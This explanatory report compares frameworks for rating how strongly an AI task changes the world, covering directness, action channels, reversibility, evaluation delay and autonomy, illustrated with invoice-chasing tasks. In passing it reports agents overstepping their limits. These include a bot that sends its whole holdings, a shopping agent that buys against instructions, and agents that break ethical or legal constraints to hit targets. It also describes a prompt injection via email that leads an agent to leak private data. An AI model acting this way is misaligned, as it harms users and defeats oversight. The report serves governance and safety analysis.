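# Rating how strongly an AI task is coupled to the world

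## What is being rated, and five example tasks

Some AI tasks produce a document for a person to read, while others change bank balances, databases, machines or the behaviour of people who didn't request the task. Researchers, companies and government bodies have proposed ways to grade tasks on this difference, usually by scoring several properties separately, such as how directly the system acts and whether anyone can undo the result. A firm can use the grades to decide which tasks to give an AI system and where to require a person's approval.

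Tasks need grading because some mistakes do more harm than others. Someone who reads a wrong draft can throw it away and lose only a few minutes, but a wrong payment has already gone through by the time anyone sees it. Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* (2026) describes Lobstar Wilde, a trading bot that an OpenAI employee gave $50,000 and told to make no mistakes. Within three days of going live, it tried to send a stranger a small cryptocurrency tip and instead sent its entire holdings, worth about a quarter of a million dollars by its own account. If the bot had only proposed the transfer, a person could have caught the error before any money was sent.

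The same gap exists in ordinary shopping. In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), Aashis Luitel imagines a user who asks for a shirt under $30 and tells the system not to buy it. A conventional chatbot suggests a shirt and waits, but a system with access to the user's account can place the order anyway, leaving the user to dispute the charge.

Drafts can also do harm. A clerk may send a letter without reading it and miss a false claim. But the clerk had a chance to stop the letter, and the grades largely depend on whether such a chance exists and how likely it is to prevent harm.

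Treating every action like a payment would be wasteful. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports on nearly a million actions that the company's model, Claude, took for customers. Claude also classified the actions, with only 0.8% of them, or about 8,000, labelled as apparently irreversible. The company's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, which is ordinary office work. A grading scheme has to identify the few irreversible actions without delaying the rest.

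### Agents, tool calls and coupling

There is no standard definition of an AI agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two companies' definitions. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic stresses that the model directs its own process and tool use. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines an agent more broadly, as a software system that contains one or more AI models, operates within some environment and takes actions in it. The broader definition works better here because it leaves open how much freedom the agent has, which is one of the things a rating should measure.

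Agents act through tools, which are functions the model can request, such as "look up this customer" or "send this email". Lassiter and Bent describe a tool call as a response from the agent that triggers a tool to run. The model only produces text. It writes the tool's name and the details the tool needs, and the surrounding software runs the function and returns the result to the model, which then decides on its next step. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this software the "harness". The harness matters for rating because one harness may run a request to send an email immediately, while another holds the same request until a person clicks "approve".

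Many tool calls change nothing outside the system. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held a workshop on classifying tools with about 140 experts. NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium* sorts tools by purpose into perception, reasoning and action. Searching the sales ledger is perception, a calculator helps with reasoning, and an email account or a robot arm allows action. NIST also separates permission to read from permission to write, which means permission to alter something.

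Tasks also differ in what counts as finishing them. Evaluators of aid programmes have long distinguished outputs from outcomes. OECD/IsDB's *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024) defines outputs as the products and services that result from a piece of work, which are within the control of the team doing it, and outcomes as the short-term and medium-term effects of those outputs. In AI, an output-specified task is done when the system has delivered a described artifact, such as a letter or a program. An outcome-specified task is done when the world has reached some state, such as fewer unpaid invoices. A system can finish a letter alone, but whether an invoice gets paid depends on the customer. The system therefore has to find a way to influence the customer, and the instruction may not specify which methods are off limits.

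In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) gave agents built on twelve language models a performance target to reach in situations where ethical, legal or safety constraints stood in the way. The agents broke the constraints in 0% to 62.8% of cases, depending on the model, and most models did so in at least a quarter. Some versions of each scenario ordered the agent to reach the target, and others only pressured it to do so. Both kinds involve a target, so the results show that the problem occurs, but not how much rarer it would be if the agent only had to write a letter.

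Coupling is how strongly carrying out a task changes the world beyond the output handed back. This report uses the word for what the various scores are jointly meant to measure, and no framework uses it as an official term. The nearest official idea appears in NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which covers only systems whose actions can affect "external state", meaning persistent changes outside the agent system itself. NIST uses external state as a yes-or-no threshold, whereas coupling is a matter of degree. An agent that corrects one line in a shared calendar and an agent that empties a bank account both meet NIST's threshold, but their tasks should get different coupling ratings.

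### The object of a rating

Raters first have to agree on what they are scoring. Suppose a manager types, "Send Harbour Joinery a reminder about its unpaid March invoice." The firm's AI product can read the ledger, send email, place telephone calls and offer payment plans. For this job, the firm has switched off everything except the ledger and email, and a clerk must approve each message. The table gives made-up scores, from 0 (lowest) to 3 (highest), for directness of impact, which is how far the system's actions affect the world without a person stepping in.

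| Object rated | What the rater looks at | Directness |
|---|---|---|
| The task as worded | A message leaves the firm and reaches a customer | 2 |
| The system | Everything the product can do with all its tools switched on | 3 |
| The deployment | Email only, with a clerk approving each message | 1 |
| One tool call: ledger lookup | Reads a balance and alters nothing | 0 |
| One tool call: send email | A message goes out; the clerk's approval may not be visible | 2 |

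These scores are all correct answers to different questions. Two raters who agree on every fact could still differ by three points if they haven't settled what they are rating.

Published work also differs in what it rates. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) grades systems. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists eleven characteristics of the task, including its reversibility, and treats autonomy and monitoring as separate aspects of how someone delegates it. Anthropic scored individual tool calls, partly because it could not reliably link its customers' separate requests into sessions. This approach covers a wide variety of uses, but Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot see how single actions add up to a longer course of behaviour, or whether a customer has a person review the result later.

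Single tools are also hard to rate because a tool's risk depends on what else the agent can do and read in the same session. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a widely used standard for connecting AI models to tools, lets developers label a tool as, for instance, read-only or possibly destructive, but its maintainers warn that such labels cannot settle how risky the tool is. For example, if an agent that can search emails also reads material from strangers and can send messages out, an attacker can plant an instruction in an incoming email that gets the agent to find private data and pass it on.

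Rating the whole system overstates the coupling, because it counts capabilities that nobody has enabled. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) points out that ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive only if the user has enabled a suitable tool and, in some cases, supplied login details. It also ties an agent's autonomy to the system's configuration rather than its tools. Anthropic likewise treats autonomy as a feature of a deployment, shaped by the model's behaviour, how the user supervises it and the product's design.

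SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 to 5, and applies them to whichever feature is engaged at a given moment, so one car can operate at different levels on the same trip. SAE also assigns roles according to how the system is designed, not how people behave, so a driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver.

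The ratings in the following sections take the same approach. Each applies to a task in one deployment, meaning the request together with the tools, permissions and approvals in place when the system carries it out. If the firm switches on the telephone or drops the clerk's approval, the task needs a new rating. Scoring roles by design lets a firm rate a task before it starts, but it also gives the firm credit for a check that may be weak in practice. A clerk who approves two hundred messages without reading them counts the same as one who reads them all. Rating a task in one deployment also suits a firm, which knows its own settings, better than a developer about to release a model, who does not know how thousands of customers will set it up and may have to rate the system instead.

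### Five tasks at one firm

The examples all come from one imaginary firm that sells goods on credit and has trouble getting paid.

- Task A: draft a payment reminder. A person reads it and sends it.
- Task B: send reminders to a fixed list of customers. A person approves each message before it goes.
- Task C: every day, choose which overdue customers to contact, then write and send the reminders. Nobody approves them.
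- Task D: "cut overdue invoices by 30% this quarter." The system has email and telephone, and it has authority to offer payment plans and to refer debts to collectors.
- Task E: delete customer records older than seven years from the live database, by a fixed rule. A person confirms once, and there is no backup.

A, B and C are output-specified, because each is finished when the system has produced or sent certain messages. An output-specified task can still be coupled to the world, since B and C reach customers, though A on its own does not. D is clearly outcome-specified. Whether the figure falls by 30% depends on the customers and how much money they have, and the instruction lets the system choose the method, such as polite emails, generous payment plans or debt collectors.

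Task E is an awkward case. It is outcome-specified by the definition above because it ends when the database reaches a certain state, but that state is entirely within the system's control, like an output in the OECD/IsDB glossary. It is included because it combines strict instructions with serious consequences. The rule leaves the system almost nothing to decide, and a mistake in the rule could destroy records that the firm needs.

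### Six dimensions, five scores

Six dimensions describe how a task is coupled to the world. Directness of impact is how far the system's actions affect the world without a person in between. An action channel is a route by which the system can change something, such as a file, an email account, a payment service or a robot arm. Reversibility is how fully and how easily someone can undo the effects of an action; Tomašev and colleagues contrast drafting an email with sending one. Evaluation delay is the time between acting and being able to tell whether the action was good, which for Task D could be most of a quarter. Underspecification is how much the instructions leave the system to decide, about the means or the goal itself. Autonomy level is a grade for how little a person is involved while the system works.

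Autonomy and directness are easy to confuse, and Chan and colleagues regard them as closely related. They give the example of factory robots, which run for long periods without an operator but affect little beyond the product they are making. The two differ in another way in Task E, where a person confirms once and the system then deletes the records with no further human involvement.

Each task gets five scores from 0 to 3, one for each dimension, except that directness and action channels share a score. They share one because a channel matters little if a person must carry out every action on it, and a system with no channel cannot act directly. The scores are illustrative. They were invented for these five tasks and come from no published scale. A score of 0 means that the dimension adds little or no coupling, 1 a little, 2 a good deal and 3 a great deal. Because a higher score always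 means more coupling, a task whose effects nobody can undo scores 3 on reversibility.

The five scores form a profile rather than a single number. The scores only show order. A 3 for evaluation delay means a longer wait than a 1, but not necessarily three times as long. A 2 for delay also need not matter as much as a 2 for reversibility, so adding the scores is itself a problem. Anthropic similarly treats its own 1-to-10 scores for risk and autonomy as a way to compare actions, not as precise measurements.

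## Choosing among the published frameworks

Published frameworks cover most of the six dimensions, but no single framework covers them all. Five are worth comparing. Two from 2023 describe a new kind of AI system, and one from 2025 is meant to help govern such systems. The two from 2026 start from the work that someone wants to delegate. Each suits a particular reader, and a firm that uses one written for a different purpose may carefully measure the wrong thing.

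### Frameworks that describe a system

The oldest framework comes from research on algorithmic fairness and accountability. Chan and colleagues wanted that field to anticipate harms from new kinds of AI system instead of reacting to them. They used the word "agency" to stress that developers do not fully control how machine-learning systems behave, but they held that people remain responsible for the results.

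Chan and colleagues listed four characteristics and counted a system as more agentic the more of them it has, particularly in combination. They did not try to draw a line between agents and other software. Philosophers, psychologists, sociologists and computer scientists all use "agency" differently, which often causes confusion and disagreement. Two of the four characteristics, underspecification and directness of impact, are also among the six dimensions. The third, goal-directedness, is the degree to which a system acts as if its purpose were to reach a particular measurable objective. The fourth, long-term planning, is the degree to which it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions that reach far ahead.

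With such a list, people can agree that one system is more agentic than another without first agreeing on what an agent is. The list helps less when each system is more agentic in a different way, for instance when one acts more directly and the other plans further ahead.

Chan and colleagues illustrate the idea with a literature review. A person using a search engine types the queries, opens the results, reads the papers, checks their bibliographies, takes notes and edits the text. A more agentic system needs only the topic and goes through the related work itself. WebGPT, an early OpenAI model that could browse the web, did this to some extent. The user of such a system no longer has to say which papers are relevant, and may no longer be able to do so.

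The task is the same in both cases, so the extra agency comes from moving decisions from the person to the system. Either way, the result is a document that someone has to read before anything else happens, so agency can rise a long way while coupling hardly changes. Goal-directedness and long-term planning are not among the six dimensions because a system can have both and still only write a document.

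OpenAI staff produced a similar list in the same year for a more practical purpose. Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues wrote *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* because they wanted model developers, the companies that build products on the models, and users to agree on which precautions each should take. They broke "agenticness" into four components. Goal complexity is how hard the system's goals would be for a person and how wide a range of goals it can achieve. Environmental complexity includes long time horizons and the use of several external tools. Adaptability is how well the system copes with the unexpected, and independent execution is how reliably it reaches its goals with little human supervision.

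Most of the paper's four components measure ability. A program that plays every board game expertly scores higher on environmental complexity than one that plays only chess, though neither can do much damage. In the paper's own cautionary example, a user asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, which the user notices too late to get a refund. The size of the loss depends on the airline's refund terms and on how soon the user notices, and none of the four components measures either.

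Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compared seven definitions of an AI agent from computer science, including OpenAI's, and settled on four dimensions. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction or control. Efficacy is the ability to perceive and change an environment. They grade it by combining how much control the agent has with the kind of environment it acts in. Goal complexity is how elaborate a goal the agent can pursue, and generality is how many kinds of task it can do. Each dimension has levels from 0 to 5, and the four scores form an "agentic profile".

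The profiles show differences between systems that a single scale would hide. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, scores higher than ChatGPT-3.5 on autonomy (3 to 2) but lower on generality (1 to 3). Waymo's driverless car gets 4 for both autonomy and efficacy, because it acts directly on the physical world. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, gets 3 for efficacy because it could operate a browser and other software, while ChatGPT-3.5, which could only chat, gets 2. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel warn that agents built on the same underlying model may have very different profiles depending on their tools and surroundings, and they see a case for reassessing agents regularly in each deployment.

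Nature published a new version online on 12 August 2026 as *Agentic profiles for effective AI governance* (2026). The four dimensions are unchanged, and the abstract, which The Living Library reprints, differs from the preprint's mainly in wording. The definition of an agent changed more. In the preprint, agents act "across multiple domains", which fits AlphaGo poorly because it only plays Go. The new definition covers systems that act in one or more domains, according to 凤凰网's *Google DeepMind团队Nature发文* (2026), a Chinese news report on the article.

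The report describes the same four example systems, and the levels still run from 0 to 5. The advice it relays for highly autonomous systems includes action logs, hard-coded stop conditions and an emergency shutdown, whereas the preprint recommended continuous monitoring with override protocols. It also says someone should check whether human supervisors have enough time, information and authority to take over. The report describes the framework as still conceptual, with no working measurements yet and no validation of how finely it divides the levels.

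### Frameworks that describe the work

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote for people and AI agents that delegate tasks. Five of their eleven task characteristics describe what the task demands: complexity, uncertainty, duration, cost and resource requirements, which include tools and access to data. Two more are reversibility and criticality, which is how serious a failure would be. Constraints are the ethical, legal and operational limits on the work. Contextuality is how much background, some of it sensitive, the task requires. Verifiability is how hard and costly it is to check the result, and subjectivity is how far success depends on taste.

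Several of these characteristics directly affect how a task should be supervised. If the result is hard to verify, the task needs a highly trusted agent or expensive human checking. A task that needs a lot of background exposes more private information, so it is harder to give to an outsider. Designing a logo takes repeated feedback from a person, because only that person can say what looks right. The list is harder to use for scoring because it defines the characteristics without dividing them into levels. They also overlap, since a complex task will often take longer and cost more, so adding up eleven scores would count some difficulties several times.

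Singapore's framework is for organisations that want to deploy an agent. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched it on 22 January 2026, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026), a law firm's briefing. IMDA released the latest version of its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), version 1.5, on 20 May and updated it on 5 June. The framework's "four dimensions" are stages of good management, such as making people accountable and putting technical controls in place, and are not for scoring. Organisations do the rating in the first stage, when they assess a proposed use case.

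IMDA groups risk factors by whether they affect impact or likelihood. The impact factors are how much error the field can tolerate, access to sensitive data, access to external systems, and the scope and reversibility of the agent's actions. The likelihood factors are autonomy, task complexity, access to external systems, use of an outside supplier and the complexity of the whole system. IMDA added the last two in version 1.5, which drew on feedback from more than 60 companies. Access to external systems appears in both groups because an agent can leak data to those systems or disrupt them, and outsiders can use the same connection to attack the agent.

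Rating impact separately from likelihood helps with Task E, the deletion of old customer records. The system follows a fixed rule, so the autonomy and complexity factors are low, but it can permanently delete data, so the impact factors are high. An overall label of "medium risk" would hide the high impact. Task D, which tells the system to cut overdue invoices by 30%, is high on both impact and likelihood.

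IMDA leaves organisations to devise their own levels, and its document includes a case study of one that did. Dayos, a business software company in Singapore, scored each type of internal IT request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handled about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, the agent could diagnose the problem but needed an engineer's approval to act. People handled the remaining 10%, including security changes. The case study reports savings of $121,000 a year in licensing costs and is evidence that a company can sort its work this way. It gives no error rates, so readers can't tell whether Dayos sorted its requests correctly.

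### How the lists compare

The table covers only the properties that each framework lists for describing or rating something, though some of the documents discuss other properties elsewhere. "Present" means that a dimension has its own entry, under any name. "Merged" means that a broader entry, named in brackets, covers at least part of the dimension.

| Dimension | Chan and colleagues | Shavit and colleagues | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Tomašev and colleagues | IMDA |
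|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directness of impact | Present | Merged (independent execution) | Merged (efficacy) | Absent | Merged (autonomy) |
| Action channels | Absent | Merged (environmental complexity) | Merged (efficacy) | Merged (resource requirements) | Present |
| Reversibility | Absent | Absent | Merged (efficacy) | Present | Present |
| Evaluation delay | Absent | Absent | Absent | Merged (verifiability) | Absent |
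| Underspecification | Present | Absent | Merged (goal complexity) | Merged (granularity, autonomy) | Merged (autonomy) |
| Autonomy level | Merged (mainly directness) | Present | Present | Present | Present |

Some cells are judgement calls. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention underspecified objectives only at the top level of goal complexity, where they mean an agent's ability to interpret such objectives rather than how much a particular instruction leaves open. A stricter reader could therefore mark that cell "absent". For Tomašev and colleagues, the table also counts granularity, autonomy and monitoring, which they list alongside the eleven task characteristics. Granularity is how broadly someone states the objective, and a broad objective leaves the agent to break the work down.

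Autonomy has its own entry in four of the five frameworks, reversibility only in the two from 2026, and directness and underspecification only in the oldest. No framework has separate entries for more than three of the six dimensions, so a firm that wants all six has to combine frameworks.

The six dimensions leave out how much a failure would matter, which Tomašev and colleagues' list includes as criticality and IMDA's includes as tolerance of error. A firm may be equally unable to recover a deleted mailing list and a deleted set of medical records, but losing the medical records is far worse. Coupling scores would not show this difference, so a firm also needs to judge separately how serious a wrong change would be.

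Three of the five frameworks rate systems and two rate tasks, if IMDA's use cases count as tasks. Other schemes also rate systems. Lassiter and Bent rate them on environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and coherence over time. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) treats agency as a property of a system, made up of preference rigidity, independent operation and goal persistence. Engin and Hand (2025), in *Toward Adaptive Categories*, place systems on scales for decision authority, autonomy and accountability. They expect a system's position to shift as people come to rely on it, which suggests that the date of a rating matters.

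Task-based schemes are newer. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) classifies tasks by number of steps, environment and how autonomously the agent works. The classification is meant to help engineers predict which part of the surrounding software will limit performance or safety. All the schemes described here from 2023 to 2025 rate systems, but the only one from 2026 that does is Lassiter and Bent's. These are only a few papers, but the change may reflect the spread of agents into ordinary work, where firms have to decide about particular jobs.

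None of the five frameworks has a separate dimension for evaluation delay. Several of their entries involve time but measure something else. Long-term planning measures how far ahead the system looks, and duration measures how long the work takes. Task E might take a minute, but the firm might not discover a mistake in the rule until years later, when a tax inspector asks for a missing record.

Verifiability comes closest, because a long wait can make a result hard to check. But a result can be easy to check and still slow to arrive. Task D would score high for verifiability because checking whether it has worked only requires comparing two totals in the sales ledger. The score would not show that the firm must wait until the end of the quarter to compare them, while the system goes on contacting customers.

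A framework that rates systems cannot easily include evaluation delay, because the delay depends on the task. With the same agent, it may take seconds to find out whether a program passes its tests but months to find out whether a customer keeps to a payment plan.

### Which framework for which decision

Someone delegating work does best with a task list. The firm can describe Tasks A to E before choosing a product, and the description may point to a safeguard that is cheaper than a better AI system. Backing up the database before Task E, for example, would make the deletion much less dangerous, whichever system carried it out. A task list alone omits what else the chosen system can reach, such as a payment account that the task doesn't require. IMDA's factors for external access and scope of action help cover this. The six-dimension profile therefore takes directness and underspecification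 from Chan and colleagues, reversibility from Tomašev and colleagues, and action channels largely from IMDA, and adds evaluation delay.

A regulator has more use for a system profile. Like a developer, it may have to act before anyone knows how customers will use a product, and the profile indicates what kind of oversight to require. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat high autonomy as a reason for continuous monitoring, and high generality as a sign that rules for a single industry won't be enough. The main objection is that risk depends heavily on use. Engin and Hand point out that the same language model can summarise articles and support clinical decisions. They would keep risk categories but base them on scores with adjustable thresholds, much as lenders change the credit score they require when the economy changes. They caution that changing the thresholds too often would leave companies unsure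 of the rules.

Regulators could instead ask for a profile of each deployment, which *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes for banks and other financial firms. The profile states how autonomously an agent works, where it may operate, which classes of action it may take and what controls contain it. It is more precise than a profile of a whole system but takes more work to keep current, because a new model version or an extra tool can invalidate it. At the bank BNY, 20,000 employees are building agents on a shared platform. For such platforms, Hsu and colleagues suggest an additional profile that sets an upper limit on what any agent built there can do.

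Someone monitoring agents in use often sees only separate tool calls, so they need a scheme that rates each one. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), which concerns insurance against losses caused by agents, assigns default irreversibility weights to types of action: 0 for reading or searching, 0.10 for writing to a file that keeps its earlier versions, and 0.60 for writing to one that doesn't. Software can apply these weights to every call in real time, which would be impractical with a list of eleven task characteristics. The paper tells users to change the defaults where backups or approvals make an action easier or harder to reverse, so the person monitoring still needs to know something about the deployment. Like Anthropic's scores, the weights don't capture how single calls add up. In Task D, each email might get the same moderate weight all quarter, even if the system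 had started writing every day to the customers least able to pay.

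## Scoring what the task can change, and through which channels

Directness of impact and action channels share one score. To reach it, a rater can start by listing every tool and permission the system will have during the task. The rater then sorts each tool into perception, reasoning or action, and marks it as narrow or general-purpose. Finally, for each action tool, the rater checks whether a person is in a position to stop the action before it takes effect.

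### Listing and sorting the tools

The list should include permissions as well as tools because a system can use new authority through an ordinary channel. In Task D, the system is allowed to offer payment plans and refer debts to collectors, and it needs no special tool for either. For example, it can offer a customer six monthly instalments by email. Switching off a tool also may not cut off access to what the tool reached. According to *How are AI agents used?*, ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive files without its Drive tool, either through a browser with the user's login or by running code with an access token. If the system can give instructions to other agents, the list should include their tools too.

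A rater can do this sorting with a taxonomy from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. The taxonomy divides the three purposes into eleven types of tool.

| Purpose | Type of tool | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Sensors | Internal database, internet search, monitoring |
| Reasoning | Planning | Splitting a task into steps |
| Reasoning | Analysis | Calculator, simulation |
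| Reasoning | Resource management | The agent's own memory |
| Action | Authentication | Login, digital wallet |
| Action | Computer use | Operating a website or a desktop |
| Action | Running code | File operations, code execution |
| Action | Software extensions | Calendar, social media |
| Action | Physical extensions | Robot arm, laboratory equipment |
| Action | Human interaction | Telephone call |
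| Action | Agent interaction | Sub-agents, other companies' agents |

Logging in counts as an action. It changes almost nothing by itself, but it gives the system access to an account where it can do much more. A telephone call also counts as an action, even though it produces only speech. If a tool can both read and write, it is safest to classify it by what it can write.

The types show what kind of change a tool can make, but not how large it is. For example, adding a lunch to a calendar and posting to a million followers are both software extensions. CAISI offers the taxonomy as a baseline for others to adapt, and experts at its workshop raised other ways to classify tools, including by whether their effects last and how easy they are to observe.

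The third step separates narrow-purpose tools, which work in a constrained environment such as one company's payment service, from general-purpose tools, which give access to an unconstrained one. Web browsers, full desktop control and the ability to run any code are general-purpose. A narrow tool can still be dangerous, and Task E needs only one, but a rater can list everything such a tool does. A browser can do whatever any website allows a logged-in user to do, so the rater has to score the most consequential thing it could do. Code is even harder to score, because an agent that can write and run programs can build a tool that wasn't on the original list of tools.

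CAISI instead combines three levels of permission (read-only, constrained writing and unrestricted writing) with whether the environment is trusted. A coding agent in a trusted repository has unrestricted writing, while a browser has constrained writing in an untrusted environment. *How are AI agents used?* would call the browser's environment unconstrained. The choice of label affects a firm's score, and the more cautious "unconstrained" is better here because the browser's limits depend on websites the firm doesn't control.

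### How common action tools have become

*How are AI agents used?*, by Merlin Stein of the UK AI Security Institute, applies CAISI's three purposes to 177,436 tools. All of them use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in which developers package tools into small programs called servers. Stein searched GitHub for projects that mentioned "mcp server" and had at least one star, then added servers from Smithery, a registry of such programs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked whether each candidate was a real server, and Stein kept only those with clearly described tools. This cut 73,338 candidates to 19,388 servers.

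The same model labelled each tool as perception, reasoning or action from its name, description and required inputs, and human checkers agreed with about four in five labels. It labelled whole servers as narrow or general-purpose, because the tools on one server usually work in the same environment.

To estimate use, Stein took monthly downloads from NPM and PyPI, the standard sources of JavaScript and Python packages. He could match 3,854 of the servers to download figures. Action tools rose from 27% of estimated use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Among servers published by registered companies, their share rose from 21% to 71%. Tools for particular programs drove the early growth, and tools for operating a browser or a whole computer drove the later growth. General-purpose tools grew from 41% to 50% of downloads, and 94% of downloads of general-purpose servers involved the ability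 to act.

Action tools made up only 36% of the tools developers published over the whole period, so simply counting the available tools would miss much of the shift.

Downloads are a weak proxy for use, though. A download means someone installed a server, but the agent may never call it. Someone who sets up a new virtual machine every morning can add a download each time, and a company that keeps its own copy of the package adds none. The data also omit remote servers and ready-made connectors inside chatbots, which is how many office workers would encounter these tools. Stein suggests the figures may mostly show what developers are trying out.

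The count also treats one installation as one use of every tool on the server. If a server has two tools that read web pages and ten that click or type, a person who installs it only to read pages adds two uses to the perception total and ten to the action total. The action share could therefore rise because popular servers contain more action tools, even if agents acted no more often. Thirteen servers account for 79.3% of NPM downloads, so a wrong label on one popular server could also noticeably change the result.

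The direction of the trend is more believable than its size, since it also appears in the companies' own servers. But the trend mainly reflects programming. Servers for software and other IT work received 90% of downloads, while those for business management, finance and customer service received only 5%. A firm that uses an agent to chase invoices therefore can't infer from the 65% how often that agent will act, and has to look at which tools it has switched on.

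### The efficacy matrix

Two action tools can differ greatly in what they change. In their 2025 preprint, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use a matrix to grade this difference and produce the efficacy scores in their agentic profiles.

The rows of the matrix are four degrees of impact. An observation-only agent can't change anything. A constrained agent has few actions, or actions with little effect, and its changes are usually local and temporary. An intermediate agent can make substantial and lasting changes to several parts of its environment, sometimes producing a new stable state that would not have arisen naturally. A comprehensive agent can reshape the environment in many ways and comes close to controlling it.

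The columns are three kinds of environment: simulated, mediated and physical. A simulated environment has strict boundaries and can often be reset. In a mediated environment, the agent affects the real world only through people, who have to interpret its output, decide or act. In a physical environment, the agent handles tangible objects directly, and the results can't simply be reset.

| Degree of impact | Simulated | Mediated | Physical |
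|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |
| Intermediate | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Constrained | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Observation only | E.0 | E.0 | E.0 |

AlphaGo gets E.1 because, although it plays Go superbly, it can't alter the rules or anything outside the game. ChatGPT-3.5's efficacy score of 2 corresponds to E.2, and Waymo's score of 4 to E.4. The top level, E.5, is for systems such as a fully autonomous controller of critical infrastructure.

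Except in the bottom row, where the agent has no effect on its environment, the level rises by one with each step up or to the right. A constrained agent in a physical environment therefore has the same level as an intermediate agent that works through people. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present these levels as rules of thumb for judging a system in advance. They accept that the relative weight of the environments may need to change for particular uses, and that the matrix could also account for an action's speed, scale and reversibility.

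### A payment that fits no column

Suppose a system pays a $5,000 supplier invoice by bank transfer without human approval. The environment isn't simulated, because real money leaves the account. It isn't mediated, because no person turns the system's output into a transfer. It also doesn't fit the definition of a physical environment, because a bank balance is hardly a tangible object in a material space.

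This gap is awkward because Kasirzadeh and Gabriel introduce efficacy with a financial example, contrasting an AI adviser that can only recommend trades with one that can carry out market transactions worth millions of dollars. The second adviser is as hard to place as the invoice payment, and so is an agent that emails a customer or deletes a database. Most of the actions in Tasks C, D and E therefore have no obvious column.

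Their E.3 rating for Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggests how they might respond. They describe the model as acting mainly in a mediated environment, with some capacity to shape the world more directly. If the invoice payment also goes in the mediated column, and its impact is constrained, it gets E.2, the same level as ChatGPT-3.5, which could recommend a payment but not make one. The matrix would then no longer separate making a payment from recommending one, as it was meant to.

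Putting the payment in the physical column gives E.3, which is more sensible. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel separate environments by whether changes persist, whether anyone can reverse them and how they affect others, and a bank transfer resembles a physical act in all three. The supplier can spend the money, and restarting the software won't bring it back. But this puts office software in the same column as industrial robots, even though a bank may recover a mistaken payment more easily than a surgeon can repair a crushed hand. A fourth column for direct digital action would separate the two, but someone would have to rank it against the others.

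Stein's study includes a scale that deals with payments more neatly. The language model graded each server from 0 to 4:

- 0: no payment functions
- 1: shows payment information only
- 2: creates a payment request or link but does not carry out the payment
- 3: carries out payments through another company, such as PayPal
- 4: carries out payments directly, for example in cryptocurrency

For directness, the step from level 2 to level 3 matters most. At level 2, somebody still has to follow the link and pay. At levels 3 and 4, the software can move the money itself, though whether a person must approve the transfer first also depends on how the firm set up the agent. Levels 3 and 4 differ more in who could refuse or refund the payment. Stein counted 47 servers that could make payments in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026, so the case that the matrix handles badly is becoming more common.

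### Measuring control in bits

Raters using the matrix must judge for themselves whether an agent's impact is constrained, intermediate or comprehensive. In a footnote, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest measuring this impact with "empowerment", a quantity from research on animals and robots. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) defines empowerment as the largest amount of information an agent could send from its actions through the environment to its own later observations.

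The idea treats the world as a telephone line on which the agent sends messages to itself. It picks an action, the world changes, and the agent looks at the result. If the result always reveals which action it picked, the line carries a lot of information. If every action leads to the same result, the line carries none. *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality* gives the formula for a single step:

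E = max I(S; A)

A is the action and S is what the agent observes next. I(S; A), the mutual information, is how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the observation, measured in bits. "Max" means the calculation uses whichever mix of actions makes this number largest, so empowerment describes what the agent could do, regardless of what it usually does. When the result of each action is certain, the formula reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of results the agent can tell apart.

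Only distinct results count toward empowerment. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) considers an agent with 100 actions. If all of them do the same thing, its empowerment is zero. If 99 do one thing and the last does another, its empowerment is 1 bit, because it has two real choices. In the second case, choosing among the 100 actions at random would give less than a tenth of a bit, because the unusual action would rarely come up. This property is useful for rating risk because a delete command counts in full even if the other 99 commands are harmless and the agent seldom uses it.

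Empowerment ignores how much each result matters. An agent that can set a screen to red, blue, green or yellow has four distinguishable results, so its empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. An agent that can keep or delete the firm's customer database has two, so its empowerment is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. By this measure, the agent that picks colours has twice as much control. Making the database bigger doesn't raise the score, because keeping or deleting a million records is still one choice between two results. An agent that can highlight any one of 1,024 rows on a screen gets 10 bits. If the delete command fails half the time, leaving the database intact, the second agent's empowerment falls to about 0.32 bits, even though it could still delete the whole database.

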